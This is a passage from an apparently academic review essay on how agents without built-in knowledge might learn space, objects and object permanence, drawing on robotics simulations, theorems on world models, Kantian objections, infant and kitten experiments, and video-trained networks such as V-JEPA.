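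For Monty, as in Laflaquière and Hemion's definition, knowing an object means knowing what a movement across it would reveal. Monty's reference frame makes this knowledge much more compact. An object with 1,000 sensory states has about a million transitions between them, and Laflaquière and Hemion's agent has to check each one. Monty stores 1,000 points and calculates the movement between any two from their coordinates.

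Monty learned 77 household objects, each in 14 orientations. It then identified 98.6 per cent of them correctly in those orientations and 93.0 per cent in new ones. When Leadholm and colleagues combined new orientations with sensor noise and made every surface the same blue, it still identified 73.1 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for guessing. It could also learn the objects one after another with little loss, because storing a new object leaves the earlier models unchanged. A standard image-recognition network that learned the objects in the same order forgot the earlier ones.

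During training, Leadholm and colleagues presented each object to Monty by itself and supplied the object's identity and orientation. Monty therefore never had to learn to separate a mug from the shelf under it. Its results are strong evidence that movement and a coordinate system are enough for recognising objects, but they don't show how an agent could come to divide the world into objects.

### Where an object ends

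A predictable group of sensations is only part of what people mean by an object. They also expect an object to have boundaries, to keep existing when nobody senses it, and to be a particular thing even if there are others just like it.

By Laflaquière and Hemion's definition, a cup and the table it is glued to are one object, because every movement from the cup's handle to the table's edge stays reliable. Le Hir and colleagues got the same result with two patterns that always moved together but didn't touch.

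Infants do something similar. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) describe studies in which infants of about five months saw two objects side by side. The infants tended to reach for the pair as a unit if the objects were still or moved rigidly together, and to reach for the nearer one separately if the objects moved relative to each other. One infant grasped a matchbox as soon as it began to slide across a tilted book.

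Infants also use shared motion to group visible parts whose connection is hidden. In *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth*, Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986) report that four-month-olds perceive an object whose middle is hidden as one thing if its visible ends move sideways together. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that this depends on the object's real motion, not on any shift in its image. The naive agent can draw the same distinction because it knows when it has moved.

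So treating the glued cup and the table as one object is a reasonable response to the evidence. An adult still distinguishes them because she knows about cups. The agent could too if it had known this cup before the gluing. If the cup moved freely for 300 scenes and then stayed glued for 50, movements from cup to table would have held in about 50 of 350 scenes, or 14 per cent, and the agent would still count two objects. If the cup was glued from the start, the agent would have to notice that it resembles other cups and treat it as part of a larger object. This would require groups within groups, and Le Hir and colleagues suggest hierarchical processing of this kind as a next step.

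How predictable a shadow is depends on the floor. A shadow darkens whatever lies under it, so on a patterned floor the readings inside it change as it moves, and few transitions hold. On a plain floor under a distant lamp, the shadow of a sliding box keeps its outline, and its edges are as predictable as the box's. Because the box and its shadow always move together, the agent would take them for a single object.

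Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998), in *Infant sensitivity to shadow motions*, point out that shadows break rules that infants apply to material things. Two shadows blend when they meet, and a shadow can break apart as it passes from one surface to another. A shadow also moves with the object that casts it, often without touching that object. Infants of five and eight months looked longer at a moving shadow than at a still one, so they at least noticed the motion.

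An agent could exclude shadows by touching things or trying to push them, because it can feel and push a box but its hand passes through a shadow. Modayil and Kuipers's robot could also exclude shadows, because a shadow doesn't change the distance that a laser measures.

A cat has the opposite problem, because it is one thing but isn't rigid. The movement that leads from its nose to the tip of its tail changes when it curls up. The formula requires a reliable movement between every pair of states, so under the definition a cat is at best several objects, such as its head and paws. The agent may not find even these, because the cat moves while the agent explores it, and Le Hir and colleagues report that objects are harder to find the more often they move.

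The agent could instead require only that a chain of short, fairly reliable movements connects all the parts of an object. A cat would meet this weaker requirement because its neighbouring parts stay close together even when its posture changes. The agent would also treat the cat and its cushion as one object, but only until the cat got up.

The agent could also follow the cat as a whole, as Modayil and Kuipers's robot did with people. When two people walked through a room some distance apart, the robot tracked each as a moving group of readings, without requiring their shapes to stay fixed. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* notes that animals and other agents break the rule that objects don't change their motion abruptly. A tracker that relied on smooth paths would therefore often lose a cat. The robot's tracker allowed more abrupt motion, because it accepted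 any group of about the right size within a metre of the previous one.

### Objects out of sight

When a ball rolls behind a screen, the agent keeps its record of what the ball is like and can recognise the ball when it comes out. But the record doesn't include where the ball is now or whether it still exists. In Laflaquière and Hemion's calculation, hiding the ball has the same effect as removing it, because the ball's transitions fail in that scene either way.

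More experience of the same kind would not solve this, because the agent records only what holds from scene to scene, and the ball is behind this screen only in the present scene. The agent also needs a memory of the present scene that includes the ball's position. With a map of space like those that agents can build from compensation, it could then predict that moving its sensor around the screen would bring back the readings it gets from the ball.

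Modayil and Kuipers's robot has a map but lacks this kind of memory. If a group of readings disappears with no clear successor, the robot stops tracking it. Modayil and Kuipers compare this to a young child's lack of "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight.

Researchers disagree about when infants acquire object permanence, as *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* explains. The psychologist Renée Baillargeon placed an object behind a screen that swung like a drawbridge. Infants as young as three and a half months looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through where the object stood. Yet nine-month-olds who have found an object in one place often search there again after it is hidden somewhere else. Jean Piaget studied these errors and concluded that infants' understanding of permanence was still fragile.

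*Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (2020) measured pupil size to test whether infants expected a hidden object. It found this expectation at 18 months but no evidence of it at 10 months. Long looks in the earlier experiments might reflect a preference for certain displays, and search errors might come from habit rather than ignorance, so none of these measures settles the question alone.

How much the definition leaves out depends on when infants acquire object permanence. If the later dates are right, infants divide the world into separately moving things many months before they reliably expect hidden ones to persist. An agent with predictable groups but no permanence would then resemble an infant at that stage. If infants have permanence at three and a half months, it may be part of their notion of an object from very early on.

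Piaget also devised a harder test, which *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* describes. An experimenter puts an object in a container while the child watches, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the object there, and then shows the child the empty container. The child last saw the object in the container, so remembering that isn't enough to find it. The child has to work out that the object must be behind the screen. An agent could do the same only if it could update its memory of the object's position without sensing the object, and then revise that position when the container turned out to be empty.

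### This cup and not another

Two identical cups on a table are one object by the definition, because the agent can get every reading from either of them. Le Hir and colleagues confirmed this with two copies of a pattern, which the agent combined into a single group. The agent has learned a kind of object, so whatever it learned from one cup applies to the next. But it can't count the cups, and it would not notice if one of them disappeared.

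Le Hir and colleagues suggest adding memory and a notion of position. Two cups can't be in the same place at once, so an agent that kept track of places could give each cup its own record and update it as the cup moved. Modayil and Kuipers's robot works roughly like this, but it failed to keep one record per person when two people walked close together. It merged them into one group and started a new record for the pair. When they separated, it kept that record for the person on the right and started another for the person on the left. It had now created four records for two people, and none followed either person all the way.

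When an agent loses track of an object, properties specific to that object could help identify it, even if they are invisible. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, gave Monty four boxes with identical surfaces and a heavy ball hidden in a different place inside each. By sensing the surfaces alone, Monty identified 25 per cent of the boxes correctly, the rate expected by chance. Goria then added the laws of motion for rigid bodies, so that each guess about which box it was also implied how the box should fly when thrown. After three throws, Monty identified 79 per cent correctly.

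In another experiment, Monty received 40 unlabelled episodes, each with five throws of one box, and no information that there were several boxes. In all three runs it ended with four variants of the same surface, each containing the episodes of one box. Its first pass produced the right number of variants but put episodes in the wrong ones, which it corrected by going back over the stored episodes. The method failed with mustard bottles, producing nine variants instead of four, because the hidden weights changed the bottles' flight too little.

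But these variants are still kinds. Two boxes with the weight in the same place would share a variant, and the agent could tell them apart only by keeping a continuous record of where each had been. If someone shuffled them while its sensor pointed elsewhere, the agent could not work out from later observations which was which. A person couldn't either, but she would know that one of them was the box she had held before. To represent that, the agent would need a separate record for each box, which it could keep even when it no longer knew which box the record belonged to.

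## How much has to be built in

In all the simulations described so far, the naive agents had more to work with than motors, sensors and a memory. The simulations used shortcuts to save computing time, the simulated world was designed to behave conveniently, and the agents had general equipment for learning, such as a drive to predict. If any of this contained knowledge of space, the agents did not start without a world model.

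A relabelling test helps to find built-in knowledge. Suppose we replace each motor value and sensor reading with its own arbitrary word. The agent can still tell whether two readings are the same, but not whether they are close together or which is larger. It can still find its points of view, because it only has to notice equal readings. Without noise, it can also find Terekhov and O'Regan's matching functions, but not the distances they derive from those functions. Anything the agent can no longer do depends on structure in the numbers, and that structure may or may not be spatial.

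| What the designers supplied | Where | Type | Spatial knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's true geometry and the object's true displacement | *Discovering space* | Shortcut | Yes |
| The number of dimensions of the map | *Discovering space* | Shortcut | Yes |
| A filter that selects readings with high contrast | Laflaquière and Hemion | Shortcut | Yes, about the sensor |
| The number of groups to look for | Laflaquière and Hemion | Shortcut | No, but it concerns objects |
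| Motor values that move the sensor equally far everywhere | Laflaquière and Hemion | Simplified body | Yes |
| Surroundings that hold still during exploration | Both | Condition on the world | No |
| Separate motor and sensory channels | Both | Learning equipment | No |
| A distance between motor states | *Discovering space* | Learning equipment | Very little |
| A drive to predict | Laflaquière and Hemion | Learning equipment | No |

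### Shortcuts and simplified bodies

The program in *Discovering space* found compensating postures by adding the object's true displacement to the eye's position, then searching for joint angles that would put the eye there. It did not use the eye's six light-sensitive cells in this search or in tracing the loops of equivalent postures. When the program rearranged the lights at random, it set the displacement to zero, so the agent never had to distinguish a rearranged object from one that had moved.

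The simulation therefore shows what map an agent could build if it recognised a recovered sensation, but not that this agent's eye was good enough to do so. *Discovering space* calls such shortcuts "unrealistic from a developmental standpoint" and suggests that exploration or a neural network could replace them. A network that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained a year later makes that suggestion more plausible, because it found similar structure using only motor values and sensor readings.

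Laflaquière and Hemion used a contrast filter only to reduce the number of readings their program had to process, but the filter builds in knowledge of how the sensor's cells are arranged. For the sensor with three cells, it subtracted half of each neighbouring reading from the middle one, and the program kept the sensory state if the result was above 0.4. This rule requires knowing which cell is in the middle. The filter for the square sensor also gave the cells beside the centre three times the weight of those at the corners, which reflects how far each cell is from the centre. An agent that received its readings in a scrambled order could not use either filter. Laflaquière and Hemion say that another filter would select different readings but lead to the same kind of result, which is plausible because their definition of an object doesn't include contrast.

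They also note that a standard calculation could estimate the number of groups from the agent's own records, so nobody would have to set it by hand.

The assumption that a given motor change always moves the sensor the same distance is harder to excuse. Because of it, Laflaquière and Hemion's agent starts out knowing which of its movements are equally long, something the agent in *Discovering space* had to learn. Their account of objects therefore depends on an account of space that has to come from a different simulation.

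It is harder to decide whether the distance between motor states counts as built-in spatial knowledge. *Discovering space* builds its first map from differences between joint angles, and the relabelling test would destroy that map, because arbitrary names don't show which postures are close together. The agent relies only on its body working smoothly, so that a small change in a motor value has a small effect. Although an engineer would call joint angles spatial, this smoothness is as true of a pupil or a volume knob as of an elbow. The program did include a more specific fact, that a joint returns to its starting position after a full turn, but the agent could learn this from how its sensations repeat.

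### Conditions on the world

Requiring the environment to stay still while the agent explores does not build any knowledge into the agent. The only assumption that *Discovering space* treats as fundamental is that the agent can, on average, move more often than its environment changes. Laflaquière and Hemion add that the agent need not finish exploring the scene between changes, as long as it covers a significant part of it. Ordinary rooms mostly meet this condition.

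However, designers also choose which changes occur, which affects what the agent learns. In *Discovering space* the object could shift but not turn, so the agent's map left out orientation. The agent was not told which changes were spatial, but the designers had made shifts the only changes it could compensate for.

### A minimal set of assumptions

How much of this can an agent do without? Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction for a Naive Agent*, try to state precisely when an agent can learn to predict its sensations. Their agent works under nearly the same restriction as the relabelling test. It can check whether two readings are equal and whether two actions are the same, but it cannot rank readings or measure differences between them. It has no separate reading of its own posture either. They prove that it can learn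 to predict the result of an action under these conditions:

- The agent can reverse every action, if necessary with a series of other actions.
- The surroundings don't change during an action, though they may change completely between actions.
- All the cells of the sensor respond to the world in the same way, and the agent can compare their readings.
- The action is "conservative", which means that afterwards every cell senses a place that some cell sensed before.
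- The surroundings are varied enough for different places to give different readings.

Let b stand for the body's posture and location together, and ab for what they become after action a. Let Rᵢ(b) be the place that cell i senses. Suppose that

Rᵢ(ab) = Rⱼ(b) for every b.

After a conservative action, each cell senses exactly what some cell sensed beforehand, whatever the surroundings contain. The action therefore always shuffles the cells' readings in the same way. Godon and colleagues also prove that these shuffles combine just as the actions do, so the agent can learn how its movements combine by combining shuffles, without observing where it is. They define an action by where it takes the whole body, so their method also works for an agent that travels, unlike Terekhov and O'Regan's.

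In their simulation, a wheeled robot carries a camera of 10 by 10 cells beneath a picture. It has seven actions: staying still, moving one pixel in any of four directions, and making a quarter turn either way. For each action, it keeps a table with an entry for every pair of cells. Each entry starts at 1, meaning that the first cell's reading might reappear in the second, and changes permanently to 0 if the reading fails to reappear there.

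In one run, the robot completed the tables after about seven tries of each action. It never needed more than five tries under a detailed part of the picture, but under a patch with little contrast it needed about 17 on average and sometimes 35. By multiplying the tables, the robot found which actions undo each other, that shifts give the same result in either order, and that four quarter turns bring it back to where it started. When Godon and colleagues left out the action for moving left, the robot found that it could replace it by turning clockwise, backing up and turning anticlockwise.

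This agent starts with far less built in than the others, but its designers still had to use their understanding of space to fit its body to its task. Its steps are exactly one pixel long, and its turns map the square camera onto itself. The robot was never told about the match between its steps and its pixels. If it moved half a pixel at a time, one cell's reading would generally not reappear exactly in another. Even with one-pixel steps the match isn't perfect, because each step brings new scenery to the 10 cells along one edge.

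Noise would also be a serious problem, since one wrong reading could permanently erase a correct entry. Godon and colleagues concede that exact readings are unrealistic and propose replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities. Their conditions are sufficient, but they don't claim that all of them are necessary.

### Whether a drive to predict breaks the Z condition

Whether a drive to predict breaks Taddeo and Floridi's Z condition depends on whether it counts as a semantic resource.

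Taddeo and Floridi's treatment of rival robots suggests that using prediction error breaks the condition. Müller reports that they objected to Kismet, an MIT robot with an expressive face, because something in it marked certain data as worth maintaining and so set a standard of success. Müller agrees that any such standard breaks the condition. Prediction error is also a standard of success, because it ranks some internal states above others by a rule that a designer wrote.

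A program can check an agent's predictions by comparing each guess with the sensor reading, without any information about what either represents. The rule would stay the same if someone replaced the agent's camera with a microphone. But a rule that rewarded the agent for finding red balls would require its designer to know what a red ball is and find a way to detect one.

The second answer is better, because the condition bans only semantic resources, and a standard or goal need not have a meaning. But anyone who accepts it can't dismiss Kismet merely for having a standard of success, and would have to show that the standard was semantic. The stricter reading rules out every agent that learns by reducing its errors.

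The drive is not completely neutral, though, because a squared error gives more weight to sensors whose readings vary widely. A designer can therefore influence what the agent learns first by scaling its sensors, but this bias does not yet supply a meaning. The contrast filter and the preset number of groups come closer to breaking the condition, because they give the agent what a person already knew about the sensor or the scene. Laflaquière and Hemion argue in defence that their agent could manage without either.

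### No built-in model, or no model at all

An agent can start without a world model and still acquire one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for predictors of how a system changes, video generators and learned simulators, and that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. By that standard, Laflaquière and Hemion's agent acquires a world model, because its table of transitions predicts what it will sense after a movement.

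Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, made the more radical claim that an intelligent agent may need no model at all. His *Intelligence without representation* (1991) described robots built from layers that each connected sensing to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central map to consult or update, because it could sense its surroundings again. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. Brooks also complained that researchers who gave their programs tidy descriptions of the world had already done the hard part themselves.

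*Discovering space* takes a position between these two. It does not claim that the agent needs an explicit map, like the flat grid in its simulation, because the distances between points of view already contain the spatial information. The agent used only those distances to plan its reaching movements. On this account, spatial knowledge is the ability to predict, for example, that certain other postures would give the same sensation as the present one. An agent that can make such predictions has a model in the loose sense, even without a map.

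### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't succeed at a wide range of long tasks without containing a model. Their theorem makes several assumptions about the world and the agent:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads to a given result never changes.
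- The agent observes the state of the world completely and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n steps, including goals that offer a choice between two tasks.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let q be the probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that an observer can calculate an estimate q̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

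|q̂ − q| ≤ √( 2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a robot has to push it ten times, closing it after each success. The observer lets the robot choose between two tasks. The robot succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most k times, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so it can only choose the more likely outcome.

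With k = 6, the probability that the door opens at most six times is only 0.35, so a perfect robot presses red. With k = 7, the probability that it opens at most seven times is 0.62, so the robot presses green. This switch from red to green shows that the median number of openings is seven, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The robot may have to walk back to the door between pushes, but this doesn't affect the odds because it can always get there eventually. A less competent robot might switch a little too early or too late, so the formula includes δ.

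A goal with ten pushes has 21 steps. If the robot is perfect, the formula limits the error to at most about 0.14. With 1,000 pushes, the limit falls to about 0.014. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about what happens next. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at these immediate goals.

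The experiments also included agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The observer could still recover the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) also published the result as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" better describes the proof, which shows that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour. They say explicitly that it doesn't show what the agent knows, or that the agent uses the model for planning. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem. It doesn't apply to his robots, which did only a few things. If someone extended one until it could achieve many long goals, its behaviour would contain a model, but no part of the robot would have to look like a map.

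The theorem also doesn't show whether the model is learned or built in. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must have learned one, but the proof is based only on what the agent does, and an agent with a built-in model could make the same choices. The theorem is evidence that a general agent has a model, though the whole model could be learned.

A further difficulty in applying the theorem to naive agents is that they never observe the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random, if δ is below one half. But the goals still concern the true state of the world, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only observations, a perfect agent would not need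 to know the underlying world. For instance, an agent whose sensor always gives the same reading can do as well as possible at every goal about its readings without knowing anything about its surroundings.

A naive agent can set itself goals only about its own sensations and actions, so neither theorem proves that it must have a model of the world that causes those sensations. It may need only a model of how its actions change its sensations, which is what it learns according to research on sensorimotor invariants.

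### Kant's objection

Another objection is that an agent could not learn even this much without having some concepts first. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that people can't get the idea of space from experiencing things outside them, because experiencing things as outside them and in different places already requires that idea. He also held that a mind needs concepts such as cause and substance to turn sensations into experience of a world.

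Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, argues against symbol grounding. He sees it as a return to the doctrine that every concept comes from experience of its instances. He thinks Kant refuted that doctrine, since a creature with no concepts could not experience anything as an instance of anything. Sloman adds that scientific concepts such as "gene" and "electron" don't come from experiencing genes and electrons, but get most of their meaning from their place in a theory, which observations only loosely "tether" to the world.

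Researchers who study naive agents can reply that a general learner is enough. Godon and colleagues' robot has to recognise equal readings, keep records, track which action it has chosen and combine its records. Sloman is right that an agent without any such abilities would learn nothing, but none of them is specific to space. An agent with similar abilities and the right sensors and actions could treat musical pitch as its space, as Terekhov and O'Regan suggested.

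A defender of Kant could answer that the robot has learned only how its readings get rearranged, and that only its designers, who already understand space, interpret a rearrangement as a step to the left. That is a reasonable worry about what the robot's internal states represent, but the original objection was about whether the robot could acquire those states without prior spatial concepts.

Poincaré's version of the objection, that the mind supplies the idea of a group, is harder to answer. Godon and colleagues' robot discovers which group its own actions form, but it doesn't discover that two actions in a row make another action, because its program multiplies the tables from the start. The simulation therefore supports Poincaré's view, that the mind supplies the general idea and experience picks out the particular group, better than it supports the view that the mind starts empty.

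Sloman's point about scientific concepts may even help these researchers, because grounding in sensorimotor invariants doesn't have to be the doctrine he attacks. In *Discovering space*, no single sensation is an experience of distance. The agent's notion of distance comes from a rule that assigns the same length to many changes of viewpoint, and individual sensations affect that notion only through the rule. This is closer to what Sloman calls tethering than to learning a concept from its instances.

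### What happens in more complex scenes

If a general learner is enough, its methods should keep working as bodies and scenes become more realistic, but so far there is little evidence that they do. *Discovering space* considers an agent with two arms. To compensate for a moving object, the agent has to move both hands together as if a rigid bar joined them, which it would rarely do when exploring at random. *Discovering space* proposes that the agent might first learn a separate space for each arm and later combine them, but doesn't test this. The paper's method for tracing equivalent postures would also need changes for a body with more than one spare joint.

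Memory is another limit. Godon and colleagues' robot has 100 light-sensitive cells, so each of its tables has 10,000 entries. A camera with a million pixels would need a trillion entries for each action. Godon and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a principle and did not aim for a method that scales. Laflaquière and Hemion foresee a different problem for their agent. The same sensory state can occur in several objects or several times in one, so the agent would have to use the wider context to work out which object it was sensing.

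Random exploration also scales badly, as Fang found when an agent spent nearly all its time in one of four rooms. Larger predictive systems can handle much richer scenes, but their designers usually supply images with the pixels already in order, which gives the systems some knowledge that a naive agent lacks. None of the research described here combines realistic scenes with as few assumptions as Godon and colleagues make.

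These problems of memory and time support the claim that a learner without any spatial knowledge would take too long to be useful in a world as complicated as a kitchen. They are not evidence for Kant's stronger claim that no amount of experience could produce an idea of space without a prior one.

*Discovering space* accepts something like the modest claim. It concedes that nobody yet fully understands how an agent would capture the invariants in practice. It also says that natural selection has probably given animals some prior knowledge of space to speed up their learning, but that roboticists would still have to find out what that knowledge is and how to put it into a robot.

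## Whether an agent must act to learn about space

If natural selection has given animals some prior knowledge of space, they have less to learn by moving. An agent that starts with no such knowledge has to act to gain it, according to an argument in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*. The argument has two premises:

1. A naive agent can tell spatial changes from other changes only because it can cancel the spatial ones.
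2. Only an agent that acts can cancel a change.

An observer that receives sensations but never acts would therefore never acquire a concept of space. Terekhov and O'Regan make an exception for an agent that already knows that space exists, which might reconstruct it without acting. They add that the surroundings must be varied enough for movement to change what the agent senses, citing kittens that were raised among vertical stripes and could not see horizontal objects move.

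The first premise concerns how an agent learns the concept, which can also cover cases beyond those the agent learned it from. For example, people count a swallow's flight as a change of place even though they cannot fly after it.

Needing action to learn a concept is also different from needing it to use the concept. Someone who has walked through a house and later becomes paralysed still knows where the kitchen is. Conversely, a rat born with a map in its brain might be unable to use the map until it walks. A further claim is that a concept counts as grounded only if the agent acts. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounded" this way, for world models that come from continuous interaction with the environment. By that definition, a passive observer has no grounded concepts, however much it knows about space.

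### Controlling a movement and knowing about it

Suppose a robot arm logs its motor values and sensor readings, and a second computer receives the log. The computer can find the matching functions φ as easily as the arm can, because their derivation does not depend on who chose the movements. The network that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained in 2019 likewise learned from random movements it did not choose. If the log leaves out the motor values, however, a reading may change and then return to its earlier value without the computer being able to determine whether the arm followed the ball or the ball rolled back. The second premise is therefore too strong, because the observer needs information about movements but does not have to make them itself.

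A theorem that seems to support the original premise in fact supports this weaker one. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, consider an agent whose internal code should mirror the effects of its actions. If w is the state of the world, f(w) is the code for it, and g is a reversible action such as a step to the right, the code must satisfy

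f(g · w) = g · f(w).

Each action must have a matching change to the agent's code for the world, so that acting and then encoding the result gives the same code as encoding first and then applying the change. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that no collection of unordered still images can determine what these changes are. In their example, an agent that can change its own colour cycles through red, green and blue in one world and through red, blue and green in another, but both worlds produce the same still images.

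They use "interaction" to mean only that the training data consist of transitions, each with an observation, an action and the next observation. The learner doesn't have to choose the actions.

The theorem also doesn't settle what an observer could learn from video, which records the order of observations but not the actions. If the agent can step both ways through the three colours, video doesn't help, because red followed by green is a step forwards in one world and backwards in the other. With twelve colours and small steps, though, a video would show which colours are neighbours, and the observer would be missing only which command moves the agent in which direction.

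Their experiment also gives a mixed result. A disc moves left, right, up and down on a plane that wraps around at the edges. From still pictures alone, a network learned two numbers that matched the disc's position up to a change of scale. But it could not learn from the pictures that a disc leaving on the right reappears on the left, so a second network had to learn this from transitions.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also wanted a code in which each action has the same simple effect everywhere. One solution places each coordinate on a circle, so that every step to the right is the same rotation:

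f(x, y) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N)).

N is the number of steps in a full turn. Each of the two circles needs two numbers, so the code needs four, and there is a proof that two are not enough. A network that had room for four numbers but saw only stills used two of them, while a network trained on transitions learned to use all four. Stills were therefore enough to learn where the disc was, and the actions added information about how the places connect. A naive agent would learn less from stills than the first network did, because the agent has no picture of itself on a plane.

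### Babies and mobiles

Control over movement still has a practical advantage. Suppose a fan startles a baby into kicking and also stirs the mobile above her cot. A recording would show the kicks and the mobile's movements happening together. If the baby also kicks when the fan is off, she will find that her kicks don't move the mobile. A recording of enough random kicks would show the same thing, but a baby who can choose when to kick can find out sooner.

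Infants may do something like this when an experimenter ties one of their limbs to a mobile. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes a study by Sloan and colleagues in which infants alternated between kicking and keeping still. Alternating moves the mobile less than constant kicking would, but it shows the infants what their kicks do.

Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, including O'Regan, simulated this kind of learning in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025). A small neural network sends 600 muscle commands to four limbs and predicts the mobile's response, which is a single number. The program also keeps an interest score for each of ten levels of activity in each limb. If the prediction is off by more than a set amount, the score for that level jumps to 1; otherwise it falls by 0.1. Training then pushes the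 limbs towards the levels with the highest scores.

In 20 simulated sessions of five minutes each, the limb connected to the mobile became more active than the others, as it does in six-month-olds. This took the model over a minute, whereas the infants seemed to do it almost at once. In a control condition, the mobile replayed its movements from the earlier sessions regardless of what the limbs did, and the model moved less, as infants do. The match with infants broke down when Spisak and colleagues removed either prediction or exploration from the model.

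However, a preference for the connected limb does not prove that the infant predicts anything. Spisak and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, that produced the same preference just by repeating movements that had been followed by an effect. Spisak and colleagues think prediction could explain why infants sometimes briefly move the limb more after it is disconnected, but infants do not do this reliably.

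The mobile studies also contain nothing spatial, since the model receives only one number from the mobile. They support a preliminary step in the action argument, that a learner can find out which changes it causes.

### The kitten carousel

The best-known evidence for the argument is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe it and the dispute that followed. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around, so that both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow step on one side and an apparent deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried ones showed no sign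 of doing so.

In a later experiment, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It passed the test only with the eye it had used while walking. A kitten too timid or clumsy to respond would have failed with both eyes, so timidity or clumsiness does not by itself explain why the carried kittens in the original study failed.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. One team suspected that the carried kittens had paid little attention to their surroundings. The team let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Neither group walked, but both could tell the two sides of the cliff apart, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to could not. Inattention could also explain the result of the experiment with one eye at a time, if the kittens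 were less alert when they were carried.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that all these kittens could still move their heads and eyes. A kitten watching a toy car could cancel the car's movement by following it with its eyes, so its success doesn't refute the second premise. But this reply removes much of the support that the 1963 experiment gave the argument, because the carried kittens could make these movements too. If head and eye movements are enough, something else must have caused the carried kittens to fail.

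One possible cause is that these kittens saw depth normally but had not learned to connect what they saw with their leg movements. Froese and Ortiz-Garin mention this possibility, and it fits the finding that each eye had to learn separately. If so, the experiment shows that kittens need to walk to learn to guide their steps by sight, which is too narrow a conclusion to support the argument.

A newer version of the experiment used mice in virtual reality. One mouse ran on a ball and its display responded to its movements, while a second mouse saw the same display whatever it did. The second mouse's visual cortex did not develop normally. Froese and Ortiz-Garin note that this mouse had neither control over the display nor any regular relation between its movements and what it saw, and either lack could have caused the problem.

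Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested whether people perceive space better when they control a movement than when they only undergo it. In each of 35 pairs, one person slid a device that vibrated according to the distance of objects in front of it, and the other rested a hand on a linked device that made the same movements. Both had to judge which of two objects was wider, when one was 5 centimetres wide and the other 8. The study found no evidence that controlling the movement helped, though several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space. Adults already have a concept of space, so the result concerns how people use that concept rather than how they learned it.

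### Learning from video

Networks that learn from video look like direct counterexamples, because they never act. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting its own internal description of hidden parts of a video. They showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and scored a pair as correct if the impossible clip produced the larger prediction error.

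The best version chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys test. A version trained on tutorial videos scored 86 per cent on object permanence, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one object can't pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner might have to interact with objects itself to learn how objects interact with each other.

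Networks did worse on later tests. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) compared four video networks on a more realistic successor to IntPhys. They scored between 50 and 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50 and people score 96. One of the networks had learned from over 1.7 million hours of video.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined what a later version, V-JEPA 2, predicts for the region where a ball is hidden. They compared its prediction with its own descriptions of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one without it. Just after a moving ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to zero. The part of the network that describes the visible frames still contained the information that there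 had been a ball, so this network too held information without using it.

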